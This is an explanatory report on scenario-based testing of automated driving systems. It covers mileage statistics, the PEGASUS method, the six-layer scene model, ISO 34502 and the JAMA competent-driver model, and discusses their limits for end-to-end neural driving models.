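# Scenario-based validation of automated driving systems and its limits for end-to-end models

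## Why test scenarios instead of parts or miles?

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather the system is designed for, make up its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might include the surface streets of one city in dry weather but exclude freeways and snow. Both terms come from a taxonomy maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*).

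Before an ADS carries the public, its developer has to show that it is safe enough, normally through a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its ODD. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the system's parts and some from miles driven on real roads. In scenario-based validation, which falls between the two, engineers put the whole system through a structured set of traffic situations in simulation, on a test track or on the road. They adopted this method because component tests and road miles each leave gaps in the evidence.

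### What testing the parts shows

Carmakers have long relied on component tests, with good reason. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research institute RAND, gives the example of curtain air bags. A laboratory can measure how fast the bag inflates and how much gas it holds across a range of temperatures and impacts, because the part is fairly simple and engineers can recreate the conditions it will meet.

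The nearest equivalent in an ADS might be a test of the pedestrian detector, the software that picks out people in a camera image. Engineers run it on images in which humans have marked every pedestrian, and its miss rate is the share it fails to find. Engineers can use the miss rate to compare versions and spot weaknesses, such as poor detection at night, but they can't tell from it alone what the car will do.

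Suppose a car's detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 frames. If the misses are scattered, the software that tracks objects between frames bridges each gap and the car brakes as it should. If they are consecutive, the car does not detect the person for a full second, during which it travels about 13 metres at 30 miles per hour. The miss rate is 1% in both cases. Even a car whose detector has a perfect score could still hit the pedestrian if another part of the software wrongly predicted that the person would wait at the kerb.

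All this assumes a modular stack, a driving system built from separate perception, prediction, planning and control parts with defined interfaces. An end-to-end model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and it may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) collects open questions about ADS testing from staff at a long-established car company. One was how to adapt unit testing, which checks each piece of software on its own, to end-to-end systems. Five practitioners rated it 4.0 out of 5 on average for importance and urgency.

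### What counting miles shows

Driving the finished vehicle on public roads tests all the parts together in real traffic. But serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate requires driving an enormous distance.

The simplest case is a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of this is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the US death rate in 2024 at 1.19 per 100 million miles. With that rate rounded to 1.2, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

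Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated a requirement of 275 million test miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the human rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

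Even this distance is optimistic, because it assumes that no deaths occur. The bound implies that a system exactly as safe as the average human has only a 5% chance of completing the required distance without a death. To have an even chance, the system would have to be about 4.3 times safer. Once deaths do occur, testers must estimate or compare rates, which requires even longer distances. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, with the human rates per 100 million miles in the column headings.

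| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the system's own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

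The German engineers Wachenfeld and Winner reached a similar result in a different way and called it the "approval trap". A carmaker can release a conventional car after testing a limited set of situations, because a licensed driver will handle the rest. Without a driver, such limited testing is no longer enough, and crash statistics are the only accepted benchmark left. German drivers covered about 210 million kilometres per fatal crash in 2012. An automated car twice as safe would need about 2.1 billion kilometres of testing for a 50% chance of showing that it is better, and would probably have about five fatal crashes over that distance. Mühlenstädt and Bause treat the trap as a problem of coverage, because the technical system must now be shown to handle everything the human driver used to handle.

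Robotaxi fleets have now driven enough miles to show how they compare with human drivers on frequent events. In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles at the recent national rate, and with numbers that small only a very large difference would show up. The miles were also driven after release,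 when passengers and other road users were already exposed to any risk.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. The rule of three treats every mile as a trial of the same system with the same λ. Change the software and λ may change, in either direction. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point about Waymo's record in Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*: the cars and their software may differ today from those that drove many of the miles. Old miles keep some value if the developer can argue that an update left the relevant behaviour alone, but that argument needs support from something other than the miles. (A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* would add road miles to the confidence that developers already had before release, rather than start from nothing.)

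An average can also hide a particular weakness. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective actions after similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injury or collision. Such incidents do not count toward an injury rate. The human benchmarks that Waymo publishes also exclude freeways, so its good record on surface streets does not contradict the ban.

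### What testing scenarios promises

Scenario testing uses situations that engineers can name, build and repeat, such as a construction closure. Kalra and Paddock listed it among the alternatives that might supplement road driving. The ego vehicle is the vehicle driven by the system under test. A scene is a snapshot of the ego vehicle's surroundings at one moment, including the road and everyone on it. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. For example, the ego vehicle travels at 60 miles per hour, cones begin to close its lane, and a truck occupies the lane beside it. In the terms of *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020), a scenario becomes a test case when it has a criterion for passing, such as "the ego vehicle touches no cone and forces nobody to brake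 hard". Engineers write scenarios at several levels of detail, from a phrase in plain words to a run with every number fixed.

The main appeal of scenario testing is efficiency, because nearly all road miles are uneventful. In trials of one emergency braking system, test drivers covered 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres between two activations of its first stage. A simulator can start a run a few seconds before the trouble, repeat it with a truck slightly closer, and run a thousand more variations overnight, without injuring anyone. Developers can also test before release and repeat the identical test on each new version of the software, which is where mileage testing is weakest. PEGASUS, a German research project, based its whole method for highly automated driving on scenarios because distance-based testing was impractical.

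In an open-loop test, the system's actions do not change what it senses next. Engineers might play a recorded drive to the model and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. If the model steers 20 centimetres too far left, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, where the human was, so the error never builds up. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect its next sensor readings, as they do on the road. If the ego vehicle drifts, its cameras record the lane from the new position, and the vehicle either recovers or drifts further. Closed-loop tests can therefore expose failures that open-loop tests miss, but they need either a real vehicle or a simulator that can generate realistic sensor data for situations that nobody recorded.

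### Harm without a fault

Scenario testing also addresses a kind of danger that older safety engineering did not cover. The standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that fails or a program that crashes, but an ADS can also cause harm when every part works as designed. For example, a system with bug-free software and a camera that meets its specification may still miss a white trailer across the road when low sun washes it out, because the design was not good enough for that situation. The absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings is called the safety of the intended functionality, and ISO 21448 is the standard for it.

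ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer can improve the design, restrict the ODD or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are worse because nobody has thought to test them, so developers have to search for them before they can deal with them. Nobody can directly measure how many remain, and new ones keep arising. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios may be complete when engineers draw it up but incomplete by the time the vehicle is on the road, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers may start behaving differently around automated cars.

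### From a passed test to a safe system

A system may pass every test in its scenario catalogue, the organised set of scenarios its developer tests it against, and still not drive safely. Neurohr and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to infer safety from the test results. The scenario classes must cover everything relevant in the ODD, or the developer must have a good reason for each omission. Where tests run in simulation, the simulator must reproduce whatever makes the real situation dangerous.

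Scenario-based testing also assumes that a small change in the scenario will produce only a small change in the outcome, a property engineers often call smoothness. Tests can sample only some speeds and distances, so engineers rely on smoothness when they treat passes at 50 and 55 miles per hour as evidence about 52. In 2020, Neurohr and colleagues doubted that this assumption holds for machine-learned perception, because such software can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input. In an end-to-end model, learned behaviour extends from the sensors to the planned path, so the doubt applies to much more of the system.

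The industry is aware of this problem. In Song and colleagues' exercise, two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how a system's architecture should change the way engineers verify it, and how to argue that testing is complete when the system is end-to-end. A literature search on the second question returned 159 distinct papers, of which the researchers judged one relevant. What must be true of the catalogue, the tests and the network for passing the catalogue to imply safe driving?

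## How does a scenario catalogue turn traffic into test cases?

Traffic has no natural units, so before engineers can test an ADS against every relevant situation, they have to decide what counts as one situation, how to describe it, and when two recordings show the same one. The German research project PEGASUS worked out answers to all three questions, and later catalogues reuse much of its vocabulary.

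PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and cost about €34.5 million, of which public funds covered €16.3 million. Its 17 partners included five carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen), the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the German Aerospace Center. They developed their method on one example, a "highway chauffeur" that follows traffic, changes lanes and makes emergency stops on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It is a Level 3 system on SAE's scale, so the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its share of the work, Speh, Brade and colleagues explain that the project studied only the driving and set aside misuse and the handover between car and person, although a Level 3 system depends on that handover.

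### Three levels of detail

Experts discussing hazards need scenarios described in sentences, engineers writing technical requirements need ranges of numbers, and a simulator needs an exact value for every parameter. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, concluded that no single description could meet all these needs and proposed three levels of description.

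A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in words. In an example from PEGASUS, the ego vehicle is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, on a curve in summer rain, when it comes up behind a slow traffic jam. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range or distribution. The PEGASUS example has ten, including the ego vehicle's speed (80–130 km/h), the jam's speed (0–30 km/h), the curve's radius (600–900 metres) and the rainfall (0.1–10 millimetres an hour). A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so engineers can run it. In this example, the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h towards a jam moving at 30 km/h, on a curve with a 700-metre radius, in rain falling at 2 millimetres an hour.

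Neurohr and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. If parameter *i* can take any value in a range *V*ᵢ, the logical scenario is the space *V*₁ × *V*₂ × … × *V*ₙ, and each concrete scenario is one point in it. Engineers can also add constraints and correlations, for instance that heavier rain tends to have larger drops. The traffic-jam scenario has ten parameters. Testing every combination of just ten values for each would take ten billion runs, or about 317 years at one run per second, so engineers have to choose which points to test.

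According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), even a concrete scenario does not specify how the ego vehicle behaves, because the test is meant to find that out.

Menzel and colleagues also noted that the vocabulary for functional scenarios depends on the system. A motorway pilot needs words for weather, while a system that parks cars in a garage may not. Engineers can't write a scenario about something their vocabulary lacks. Later researchers made the vocabulary more formal by adding a level between the functional scenario's sentence and the parameter ranges. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) discusses this "abstract scenario", which is a machine-readable description.

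### Six layers of a scene

The PEGASUS project sorted the contents of a scene into layers to check that a description left nothing out. The scheme began with four layers in a doctoral thesis and grew to six during the project. Entities moved between layers as it developed, and publications contradicted one another. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) clarified the definitions and extended them from motorways to cities. The table follows that version.

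| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, curves, permanent signs and markings | A painted stop line |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | A street lamp |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | A temporary lane marking |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people and animals, whether or not they are moving | A stationary van |
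| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, weather, state of the road surface | Ice |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, network coverage, signal states | The current colour of a traffic light |

A tree, for example, belongs to layer 2 while it stands beside the road, to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 once it lies across the lane.

The layers describe only what is physically there, without goals, expectations or any reference to the system under test, so different developers can use the same description. However, the description does not show which situations a particular system handles poorly, and Scholtes and colleagues left machine perception to future work. They also point out that engineers can test a planner on its own using only the road, the traffic guidance and the moving objects, whereas perception also depends on roadside structures and the environment. Engineers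 cannot leave those out when testing an end-to-end model, because it plans directly from sensor data.

### Sorting conflicts by the crash that would follow

Layer 4 contributes most to the number of possible scenarios, because each extra vehicle multiplies the possible arrangements. PEGASUS reduced this number with a framework by Weber and colleagues, which *Data driven Safety Assurance for Automated Driving* (Zlocki, 2019) summarises. Zlocki works at fka, the engineering company that ran the project's scenario database.

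The framework defines a "challenger" as any object that would collide with the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle continued in a straight line at constant speed. The ego vehicle would have to change speed or direction to avoid it. The challenger doesn't have to be at fault or be a vehicle; heavy cargo lying in the lane would count. Weber and colleagues classify the conflict by which part of the ego vehicle would be hit (front, side or rear) and where the challenger was at the start.

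For a collision at the front, three starting positions matter:

- The challenger is directly ahead in the same lane, and is slower or brakes.
- It is ahead in a neighbouring lane and moves across.
- It starts beside or behind the ego vehicle, overtakes and then moves across. All the starting positions further back collapse into this one, because the challenger has to pass alongside before it can get in front.

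Applying the same reasoning to the side and rear gives nine types of motorway conflict in total. Zlocki lists a tenth category, the "(non-)scenario", for driving that no challenger influences.

The description includes other vehicles only if they change the problem, and each has a defined role. An action constraint blocks a way out without itself threatening the ego vehicle, such as a truck in the next lane that rules out swerving. A dynamic occlusion hides the challenger until late. In a causal chain, something else forces the challenger to act, as when a car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to avoid a stopped truck. The chain can make the problem easier, because a system that has detected the truck can predict the swerve. These roles also reduce the number of parameters. To describe dense traffic with one gap, engineers can specify the gap's size and position and ignore the individual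 cars around it.

The result is a short list of types, each with a clear definition and a link to crash statistics. It excludes single-vehicle crashes, such as skidding off the road, and junctions, which were left to later projects. It also covers only dangers that begin with another object. If an ADS brakes hard because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, there is no challenger, so the event starts in the category for uneventful driving.

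### From recordings to a safety statement

With these descriptions, PEGASUS could set out a complete process. Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich count 20 steps in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS-Methode*. The method treats the ADS as a black box, so testers examine the vehicle's behaviour without using the internal workings of its software. In principle, this suits an end-to-end model as well as a modular stack.

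In one group of steps, engineers use laws, standards and the performance of human drivers to work out what the system must achieve, and turn these requirements into criteria for passing. In parallel, other steps collect data from test drives, field trials, driving simulators and accident databases. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how often a situation occurs. Accident records contain examples of human failure, but investigators have to reconstruct what happened before the accident.

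Zlocki notes that a car covered in sensors can influence the drivers it is recording and that nearby vehicles block its view. His company therefore filmed motorways from drones. The resulting highD dataset holds the paths of 110,000 vehicles at six locations, accurate to between 10 and 20 centimetres.

Software then searches the recordings for challengers and calculates criticality metrics, which use road users' motion to indicate how close they came to colliding. It assigns each event to a logical scenario. Under the rule in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), if the recorded values fit an existing logical scenario, the event becomes one of its concrete scenarios. Otherwise, engineers may need to create a new logical scenario. As events accumulate, the database builds up a distribution for each parameter, such as the gap at which drivers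 cut in.

PEGASUS divided the testing between three settings:

- **Simulation** covers all the logical scenarios. Software varies the parameters and looks for the boundary between situations that the system can handle and those it can't.
- **The proving ground** is for selected scenarios, including those that the system failed or barely passed in simulation. Real sensors may behave in ways that the simulated ones do not, especially during violent manoeuvres.
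- **Public roads** are for surprises. Testers plan the route, weather and time of day but do not try to stage particular scenarios. Anything new goes back into the database.

Finally, engineers fit the results into a five-level argument that runs from public acceptance through safety goals to individual pieces of evidence. The project deliberately used modest wording, calling the outcome a "contribution" to a safety statement. The argument gave reasons to believe that the method was suitable for producing safety evidence, but Speh and colleagues report that some partners thought it was about the safety of the tested system.

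### One cut-in, from sentence to test

For example, a cut-in might start as this functional scenario: "On a motorway, a slower car in the right-hand lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead, while another car follows behind." The car behind is an action constraint because it limits how hard the ego vehicle can safely brake.

Engineers turn this into a logical scenario by choosing parameters. For a similar case with a motorcycle, Speh and colleagues list the ego vehicle's speed and lane position, the lane's width and curvature, and the distances, relative speeds and accelerations of the other vehicles. The table simplifies their list, and its numbers are illustrative.

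| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.25–3.75 m | 3.5 m |
| Curve radius | 600 m to straight | Straight |
| Ego vehicle's speed | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Other car's speed (always lower) | 60–120 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 10–80 m | 30 m |
| Duration of its lane change | 2–7 s | 4 s |
| Its braking afterwards | 0–4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
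| Gap to the car behind | 10–60 m | 20 m |

In the concrete scenario, the ego vehicle is closing at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second. If neither car changes speed, they collide after 6 seconds. An ADS that brakes as soon as the other car starts to move over needs a deceleration of only 5² ÷ (2 × 30), or about 0.4 m/s². If it waits until the lane change is complete, 10 metres remain and it needs 1.25 m/s², which is still gentle. With a starting gap of 15 metres, however, the cars would collide after 3 seconds, before the lane change is complete, so the ADS can't wait that long to brake. Changing only the starting gap turns an easy scenario into a test of whether the system can recognise a cut-in early.

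Engineers still have to turn the concrete scenario into something a machine can run. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls the result an executable scenario, and *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) describes a way to produce one from keywords. Engineers usually describe the road in an OpenDRIVE file and the traffic in an OpenSCENARIO file. The OpenSCENARIO file might instruct the other car to start its lane change when the gap shrinks to 30 metres. This trigger needs care in a closed-loop test, because a cautious ADS might slow down early and keep the gap at 40 metres, so that the cut-in never happens and the run tests nothing. The scenario also needs a pass criterion, and ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing, offers a method for setting one.

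The table leaves out many details, such as the other car's paint colour, the angle of the sun, noise in the camera's signal, worn lane markings, spray from the tyres and whether the driver indicated. Some omissions are easy to fix by adding a row. Bosch's engineers knew that vehicles with unusual bodies or loads can be hard to detect, and the project built radar and camera models that included effects such as occlusion and signal noise. But each new row adds a dimension to the space, so no catalogue can have a row for everything.

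Most of these omissions do no harm when the planner receives only a list of objects with positions and speeds. But an end-to-end model receives a camera image, and to produce one the simulator has to give the other car a colour and the sun a position, even if no engineer has chosen either. So a "concrete" scenario has one value for each parameter in the table but corresponds to a vast number of possible camera images, and a test run usually tries one of them.

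### Expert knowledge or recorded data

Engineers can build a scenario catalogue from expert knowledge or from recorded traffic. The expert knowledge comes from traffic law, road-building standards and hazard analysis. Many engineers write it down as an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) presents one for urban traffic, based on the six layers. A computer can combine an ontology's entries into situations that nobody has yet observed, such as a fallen tree just beyond a temporary lane marking.

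Neurohr and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Experts may overlook an important phenomenon, and they can't work through all the combinations of the phenomena they have listed without a computer. Systematic methods make such gaps smaller and easier to see but can't guarantee that none remain.

Recorded data can correct the experts' sense of what is common, and it supplies realistic values. *The ConScenD Dataset*, for example, extracts concrete scenarios from the highD recordings to match the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping. But a data-driven catalogue relies on the recordings containing everything that matters, which depends on where they were made and what was recorded. The six stretches of German motorway in highD may not represent an ODD elsewhere. Zlocki describes inD, a companion dataset of road users at four intersections, as "a trajectory dataset, not a computer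 vision dataset". A catalogue built from it can include the exact path of every cyclist, but not how the cyclist looked to a car's camera.

Most projects combine the approaches. PEGASUS used reasoning about collisions to define its categories and recordings to fill in the distributions. This is sensible because the catalogue can then include a type of conflict before anyone has recorded it. The combination still misses anything that experts did not think of and sensors did not record. Developers now search fleet logs for such cases.

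### What PEGASUS left open

The partners had hoped to express the safety of an ADS as a single number. Speh and colleagues report that they gave up because they could not guarantee that their scenarios were complete or determine how likely any concrete scenario was. They therefore could not convert test results into crashes per kilometre and compare them with the human record.

Their analysis breaks the probability of a crash into three factors:

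P(crash) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(crash, once critical)

Scenario tests estimate mainly the last factor. The others depend on how the ADS drives before a conflict begins, so recordings of human drivers can give misleading estimates of them. An ADS that keeps a larger distance from the car in front will probably attract more cut-ins. If it encounters three times as many cut-ins as a human driver but is half as likely to crash in each, it will have 1.5 times as many cut-in crashes. Exposure, or how often a scenario occurs per mile or hour, therefore depends partly on the system under test.

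The project also lacked a way to measure whether its simulated sensors were realistic enough. Perhaps the most serious gap for end-to-end models concerns what PEGASUS called automation risks, situations that are harmless until the ADS itself makes them dangerous, like the shadow on the motorway. Speh and colleagues concluded that criticality metrics can't identify these situations in advance, because nothing critical happens until the system misbehaves. To find them, engineers need to know the system's weaknesses. Bosch's team thought the scenario database could help only indirectly, when a selected or varied scenario happened to trigger one.

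Speh and colleagues still judged the method coherent, but they warned about its assumptions, such as that one tested scenario can represent a whole class. If such assumptions are wrong and nobody notices, the method could systematically approve systems with unacceptable risks.

Two successors, both begun in 2019, extended the work to city traffic and to Levels 4 and 5, at which no person has to be ready to take over. SET Level, with 20 partners and a planned budget of €30 million, concentrated on simulation. It developed common tools and interfaces so that engineers could combine models from different suppliers to analyse, improve and test a system. VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), with 23 partners and €47 million, worked on the safety argument. It also produced the urban version of the six-layer model and a "scenario engine" that selects test scenarios by attributes such as "intersection"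 or "roundabout".

*From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* (Mosebach, 2022) describes how VVM split the safety argument into three layers. Developers must first show that they have specified the required behaviour completely and correctly enough, then that the system meets the specification under controlled conditions, and finally that it is safe in real traffic. The split makes it harder to present a good simulation result as proof of safety on the road, because that result belongs to the middle layer and the other two need their own evidence. One of the questions Mosebach listed as open in October 2022 was how different countries and stakeholders could agree on what risk is acceptable.

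## How does ISO 34502 decide which scenarios a system must handle?

Engineers can make any logical scenario so hard that no driver or machine could avoid a crash, for example by having a car cut in too closely. Developers and regulators therefore need a rule for which concrete scenarios a system must handle, and ISO 34502 is the international standard for setting one. The rule most closely linked with it is that an ADS must avoid every reasonably foreseeable collision that a competent, careful human driver could have prevented.

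Japan proposed the standard, using results from a government project called SAKURA, and ISO issued it on 2 November 2022, according to *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) from Japan's economy ministry (METI). Japanese carmakers had published their own version of the approach in 2020. The latest edition, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), gives much of the reasoning and many of the numbers.

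The scope is narrow. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) applies to limited-access highways, so a robotaxi on city streets falls outside it. It also leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between the system and its human user. Developers must apply it together with ISO 21448, the standard for harm without a fault. Four related standards support it:

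- ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary.
- ISO 34503 sets out how to specify an ODD.
- ISO 34504 provides categories for sorting scenarios.
- ISO 34505:2025 covers rating scenarios and generating test cases from them.

In mid-2026 ISO still listed the first edition of ISO 34502 as current. The carmakers' association (JAMA) cited the 2022 edition of ISO 34501 and the 2023 edition of ISO 34503 in its March 2026 framework.

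### From a safety target to a set of tests

METI summarises the procedure in six steps:

1. Set a safety target, such as outperforming a competent driver.
2. Set the range of each scenario parameter, such as the speed of other vehicles.
3. Find the critical scenarios within those ranges.
4. Run the tests.
5. Compare the results with the target.
6. If the system falls short, revise it and repeat the process.

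The target can be a rate, such as the perception software passing on a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours. If the event is rare, showing this brings back the problem of counting miles. The target can also be a reference driver, whose performance the ADS must match in each scenario. This suits a catalogue better because engineers can check it one scenario at a time.

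ISO defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. A hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs unless someone or something other than the ADS prevents it. A close cut-in is critical whatever system is driving, but hazardous only if the system can't handle it. Engineers can therefore identify critical scenarios before they know anything about the software, and a regulator can reuse the same list for different manufacturers.

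### Foreseeable and preventable

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations set out the principle in 2019. JAMA treats foreseeability and preventability as separate questions, which gives four groups of events:

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The ADS must avoid the collision | The ADS must reduce the harm |
| **Unforeseeable** | Developers collect the event and learn from it | Society relies on insurance and similar measures |

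Only the events in the top left-hand cell fall within the scope of the safety evaluation.

To decide which cut-ins are foreseeable, engineers record traffic with instrumented cars and fixed cameras. They pick out every case where a slower vehicle, no more than 100 metres ahead, moves into the recording vehicle's lane with no other vehicle between them. From these cases they estimate how often each combination of closing speed, gap and sideways speed occurs. Closing speed and gap are correlated, so engineers estimate their joint distribution, then multiply by the probability of the sideways speed, which is almost independent of both. Any combination more probable than a chosen threshold counts as foreseeable.

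Traffic data can't determine the threshold. JAMA bases it on "considerations such as social acceptability" and gives no general figure. A large fleet can also encounter a rare combination many times. If a combination occurs once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times in their first 271 million driverless miles. PEGASUS also found that frequencies taken from human traffic may not hold for an ADS.

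The evaluation also starts only once a conflict has become a real danger. If the truck ahead is carrying a load that looks likely to fall, a careful driver might drop back or change lanes. JAMA leaves out this kind of anticipation, partly because manufacturers compete on it and partly because nobody can tell at that point whether a collision will follow. A system that rarely gets into danger could therefore get the same result as one that often does.

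### Three kinds of disturbance

The Japanese approach relies on the idea that weather, roads and traffic, however they combine, can interfere with driving in only a limited number of ways. It divides driving into perception, judgment and vehicle operation, and looks for what can disturb each.

| Task | Disturbance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Perception | A truck reflects radar so strongly that the sensor misses the motorcycle beside it |
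| Judge | Traffic | A slower car cuts in |
| Operate | Vehicle control | A crosswind pushes the car on a wet curve |

JAMA presents this as an improvement on PEGASUS, whose coverage it considers dependent on the amount of data collected. That criticism is a little unfair, since PEGASUS also defined its conflict types by reasoning before using recordings. But the Japanese scheme goes further on perception and vehicle control, where recordings of vehicle paths are little help. In ISO 34502, the three-way split appears in informative annexes, which offer guidance but impose no requirements. Another annex describes a different method, criticality analysis.

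JAMA bases the vehicle-control limit on tyre grip and treats a situation as controllable while the tyres use no more than 75% of the available friction. On a curve with a radius of 460 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) needs a sideways acceleration of 27.8² ÷ 460, or about 1.7 m/s². On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can supply about 2.9 m/s², so the curve alone uses 57% of the grip if the road has no banking. That leaves 18 percentage points for wind, ruts and other disturbances.

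Traffic disturbance scenarios come from a grid that combines road type, the ego vehicle's behavior, and another vehicle's position and movement. On a stretch without junctions, for instance, the ego vehicle can keep its lane or change lanes, while the other vehicle can go straight, change lanes or turn. After removing impossible combinations, JAMA's engineers were left with 58 scenarios: 16 for such stretches, 12 for merges, 12 for places where a lane splits off and 18 for intersections. These are functional scenarios, each with its own parameters. The engineers build more complicated situations as sequences, such as a lead car braking, the ego vehicle swerving and a third car moving into the same space.

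This scheme has only eight pedestrian scenarios. The ego vehicle is at an intersection or elsewhere, it is going straight or making one other manoeuvre, and the pedestrian is already in its path or enters it. As JAMA explains, finer categories would make completeness harder to demonstrate. But broad categories achieve completeness by including little detail about each case, so a child running after a ball and an adult stepping off the kerb can belong to the same category.

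The association reports that its grid covers 99.89% of about a million scenes derived from Japanese crashes between vehicles. In the remaining 0.11%, the database classes the other vehicle's movement only as "other". Almost any crash between two vehicles with known movements fits somewhere in the grid, so the percentage mainly reflects how complete the records are.

German motorway data provide a harder test because they include other types of accident. The grid covers 6,787 of 7,567 accidents, or about 90%. Another 49 involve road features missing from the grid, which follows Japanese road-building rules. The other 731 involve illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or parking on the hard shoulder, or animals, obstacles and other unpredictable events. The grid covered only 6 of 16 American categories of motorway crash, and most of the rest involved illegal behaviour or events that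 JAMA considers unpreventable. JAMA argues that many such accidents need better enforcement as well as better technology. But wrong-way drivers are foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word, and an ADS on a motorway may meet one.

### The competent driver in numbers

Engineers decide which collisions are preventable by simulating a competent driver in the same scenario. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the ADS must avoid it too. The best-known version of this test is in UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems on motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A later proposal raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

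UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, offers two driver models as guidance. The first uses the same values as the JAMA framework, which explains where they come from:

| What the driver does | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a small sideways drift by the other car | Up to 0.375 m | Half the median width over which cars weave within their lane |
| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 s | Simulator tests with 20 ordinary drivers |
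| Moves to the brake | 0.75 s | Delay used by Japanese police and courts |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 s | Tests with trained drivers |
| Brakes at the limit | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | Tests with trained drivers |
| Sees danger ahead | 2 s or less to collision | UN guidelines on collision warnings |

This driver is better than average. In the simulator, people took about 0.8 seconds to recognise the danger in their first cut-in and 0.4 seconds in the second, when they were expecting it. JAMA chose the shorter time to represent a driver who is always alert. Ordinary drivers in the braking tests reached 0.689 g, compared with 0.774 g for drivers with safety training.

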